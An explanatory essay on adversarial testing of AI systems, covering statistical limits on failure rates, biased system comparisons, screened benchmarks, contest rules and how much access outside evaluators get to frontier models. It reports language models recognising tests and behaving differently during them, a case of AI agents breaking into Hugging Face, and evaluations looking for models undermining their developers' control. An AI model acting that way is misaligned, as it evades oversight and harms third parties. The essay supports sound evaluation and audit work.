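The judges are needed because a failure on a badly labelled item is not evidence against the system. Someone who sees only a total needs enough failures to rule out bad labels. If 5% of a breaker's labels are wrong, bad labels alone could easily cause two or three failures in a batch of 50 items. It takes about six failures before bad labels are unlikely to explain them all.

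### What 300 passes are worth

If a system fails on a proportion *p* of some kind of item, its chance of getting through *n* independently sampled items without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures in 300 items of one kind, the failure rate for that kind is below about 0.99%, with 95% confidence.

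| Items tried, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
| 1,400 | 0.21 |
| 3,000 | 0.10 |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often such inputs occur. A system that receives 100,000 of them a day could pass this test and still fail 1,000 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent, which adversarial items often aren't. Suppose the 300 items came from 30 templates, ten from each. If the system always handles a template's ten items alike, the test contains only 30 independent trials and the limit rises to 9.5%. The correct limit is probably between 1% and 9.5%, and a judge can't tell where without knowing how the breaker made the items.

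Someone also has to define what population the items are sampled from. If the organiser draws 300 items at random from last month's reviews, the limit applies to last month's reviews. If a breaker writes 300 items about idioms, the limit applies to the idiom items that this breaker would write, which is less useful to know.

The calculation does not cover an attacker who searches for failures. Even a random search gives the attacker an advantage, because the attacker can make more attempts than the tester. A system that fails on one input in a thousand has a 74% chance of passing the 300-item test, but someone who tries 3,000 random inputs has a 95% chance of finding a failure. Most attackers do better than random. A photograph classifier can label 300 images correctly after a tester adds random noise to them, but mislabel all 300 after a ten-step gradient attack that changes the pixels no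 more than the noise did. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, whereas the attack uses the gradient to find it. The 2017 image contest showed the same gap between average and worst case.

Language models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of testing a finished model from outside. A larger sample doesn't help, because the calculation assumes that the system treats test items like any other inputs.

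### Comparing systems fairly

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each get 500 of 1,000 items right. A breaker probes A and keeps only the 500 items that A got wrong. B also got 400 of those wrong. On the finished test, A scores zero and B scores 20%, although they were equally good on the full thousand. If the breaker had probed B instead, B would have scored zero and A 20%.

Phang and colleagues measured this kind of bias with their filtering program, and Bowman and Dahl's complaint about guaranteed poor scores applies most strongly to the model in A's position. Blind items are therefore better for ranking systems, because nobody selected them by looking at one system's mistakes. They can still reflect the breaker's idea of a typical system.

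Score-only access falls in between. A breaker who receives a separate score for each system can pursue the one that seems easiest to beat. If the organiser returns only the average across all systems, the breaker has no single target, but also has a harder time noticing a weakness that only one system has.

An organiser who already has items written against particular systems can still use some of them. If there are 100 items written against each of four systems, the organiser can compare systems A and B on the 200 written against the other two. This is clumsy because each pair of systems has its own test, but neither system in a pair is tested on items chosen because it failed them.

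Rankings of breakers need similar care. Suya and colleagues found papers that made a new attack look better than it was by comparing it with older ones that had less access. In one case they gave the older attack a stand-in model to use alongside its queries, and this overturned the paper's claim. A contest report should state what each breaker actually used, as well as what the rules allowed. The published potencies from FEVER 2.0, for instance, don't show which teams had queried the downloadable systems.

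### How a screened test ages

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Its makers tried candidate questions on leading models of the day and rejected those the models could answer. Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Fable 5.2 used tools, so the two scores aren't fully comparable.

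Most of the rise must be real progress, since a model can't answer three quarters of such questions by luck. But the starting score of 8% was low partly by design, because the screen removed questions the early models could answer. It therefore doesn't estimate how they would do on expert questions in general. An equally able model not used in the screening would probably have scored somewhat higher, for the same reason that B beat A.

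The screening selected questions that models at the time couldn't answer, and a later model may have different weaknesses, so a high score today shows that old gaps have closed. If someone repeated the screening with current models, scores on the new exam would again start near zero, but that wouldn't mean the models had got worse.

Like any search for low scores, screening for failures also tends to keep questions whose listed answers are wrong. The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it.

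An organiser can keep a screened test useful for longer by recording which models did the screening and setting aside a random sample of valid questions before it starts. Scores on the sample give a fair baseline, and the gap between them and scores on the screened questions shows how much of the difficulty came from the screening.

### The organiser's choices

Under score-only access, the organiser must choose a batch size. Larger batches give steadier scores, and going from 50 items to 500 cuts the standard error by about two thirds. However, a breaker who can write 1,400 good items can test 28 families in batches of 50 but only two in batches of 500. Small batches are therefore better for hand-written items, and large ones for items generated by a program.

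The number of submissions determines how many ideas an honest breaker can try and how much information a dishonest one can extract. Twenty-eight exact scores on batches of 50 give a breaker at most 159 bits, while the individual results would give up to 1,400. A total limit is fairer than a daily one, which favours teams that start early. Either limit must apply to people rather than accounts. Brown and colleagues would have allowed ten images a day from any team with an email address linked to a published paper, and let a review board admit others. They needed a limit because people had to judge every image.

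Rounding scores does little harm to honest breakers if the step suits the batch size. A ten-point step is tolerable with 50 items, but with 500 it would add more error than sampling does, so a two-point step is better. Two points is still ten times the effect of a single item, though a breaker with reliable filler can work around the rounding.

A secret final set protects against repairs that fix only the known items. Brown and colleagues predicted that their warm-up round, which used three fixed attacks, would attract "uninteresting defenses" that resisted only those attacks. In the main contest, a new program would have to withstand every image that earlier attackers had submitted. This is a sensible minimum, but passing it is no evidence that the program would withstand new images, because its developers had the old ones to work with.

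If the claim is about systems in general, the organiser should hold back some target systems as well as some items. The *Last Translation Benchmark* held back 19 models from its contributors.

If systems can decline to answer, the test needs a second secret set, made up of ordinary items. Otherwise, a system that always declined would never make a mistake, so it could never be broken. Brown and colleagues therefore required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures.

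Releasing item-level results after the test has the most advantages. Readers can find bad labels, run paired comparisons and see whether all the failures came from one template. But builders can then train on the released items, so the organiser has to write new ones for the next test. Publishing half, as the FEVER organisers did for the fixers, keeps the other half usable. Brown and colleagues planned to publish every submitted image at the end of each week and let a program's developers appeal if they disagreed with the judges. Appeals are an efficient way to check labels, because developers have a strong reason to find the bad ones.

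If the system's owner objects to any release, the organiser can still do part of this work privately. Because the organiser has the individual results, they can run a paired test and tell the breaker only whether the second wording was harder. They can also send the items that every system failed to a new reader without saying why they were chosen.

### The case for opening the system

Brown and colleagues rejected limited access because they wanted to find models that make no confident mistakes, not models whose mistakes are hard to find. Developers would therefore have to publish their trained models and the code for training and running them. An attacker could then search privately for as long as they liked, and the limit of ten images a day would apply only to the finished images. If a model survived 90 days of this, nobody could calculate a failure rate, because the images wouldn't be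 a random sample. But surviving would be much better evidence that the model can withstand a determined attacker than 300 passes would be.

Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need white-box access. Besides calculating attacks, an auditor with this access can study how the model reaches an answer, and can train it a little further to see whether its safety training only hides a dangerous ability. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the code, data, documents and internal test results, which helps auditors decide where to look.

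Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that it also matters when testers get access. Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and some of the most serious risks arise during that period. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and that questioning the model can't reveal these. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Apollo Research, testing the final version couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

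Companies have replied with objections about resources, secrecy and security. The objection about resources is clearest in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could train them further and make them dangerous in biology or hacking. It judged that few outsiders had the equipment and expertise to run the experiments, so it asked outside experts to review its methods and results, and changed the final procedure after their comments. Secrecy can't have been the main obstacle, since OpenAI was about to publish the weights. Such a review is much better than nothing, but the reviewers see only the attacks that the company thought of trying.

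Cost also limits tests of AI agents, which combine a model with other software. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October 2026 that testing a complete agent remains expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Solaiman added that evaluators need suitable expertise as well as access, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

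Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious users and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show the information to outside evaluators, who then publish their reasoning and conclusions. This is a reasonable answer to the secrecy objection, but readers of the published report still can't see the underlying information and have to trust the evaluators.

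The security objection is that every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to its account for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, other attackers probed its public infrastructure and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses.

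These incidents are a better reason to avoid sending secrets to an evaluator's office than to keep the evaluator from seeing them. Evaluators can work at the company, on the company's machines, and Casper and colleagues recommended safeguards of this kind. A technical alternative, which Suya and colleagues mention in another context, is to run the model on the tester's hardware inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor that keeps its contents encrypted. The tester can then query the model without limit, but cannot copy the weights and does not have white-box access.

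### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

Early in 2026, METR tested for risks from AI agents that companies use internally. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. This was far more access than most of the attackers in earlier sections had.

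After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to employees'. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to six METR staff, who work in its offices with company equipment. EconoTimes reports that they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

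OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four outside groups, each with a more limited assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training runs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December.

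| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can see | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | internal tools, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | redactions in set categories, as judged by Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | selected models, saved versions from training, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | redactions of confidential information; staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof |
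| Transluce at OpenAI | a handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, past transcripts | redactions; no results about models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics made the same point about the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators have narrow assignments, can't read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to staff. At least one of them, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the access to deepen.

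Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. That seems right, although a narrow assignment isn't always a weakness, since six weeks on one set of tests may produce a clearer answer than six weeks spread across a whole company. The restriction on Transluce's results is harder to defend, because Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public won't learn what it finds there. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

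Redaction has already affected one published result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. In its study of four companies earlier that year, METR had reported no such large gap between the evidence it saw and the evidence it could publish. Deeper access may therefore bring heavier redaction, though the two studies addressed different questions.

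A reader of such a report is in some ways like a score-only breaker, because both see an overall verdict and few of the results behind it. The most useful protection for readers is the evaluator's right to describe what is missing. METR was allowed to say that the redactions affected important evidence, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or declined. Apollo Research can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told it. A report that finds no problem should include these details, just as a report of a run of passes should include the number of items tested, because readers can't otherwise tell how hard anyone looked.

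### Choosing access to suit the purpose

A person commissioning a test should settle its purpose first, since access that suits one purpose can spoil another.

| Purpose of the test | Access to give |
|---|---|
| Estimate how often a system fails on one kind of input | blind, with items sampled at random from a defined source |
| Rank several systems | blind, or score-only with just the average across systems |
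| Find the largest of several suspected weaknesses | score-only, with fresh items for confirmation |
| Find the cause of a failure or check a repair | probing |
| Judge resistance to attackers who can use the product | probing, with a generous number of queries |
| Judge resistance to attackers who may obtain the model | white-box, including the code of any defence |
| Check a company's account of its training and internal use | white-box, plus records, documents and staff |
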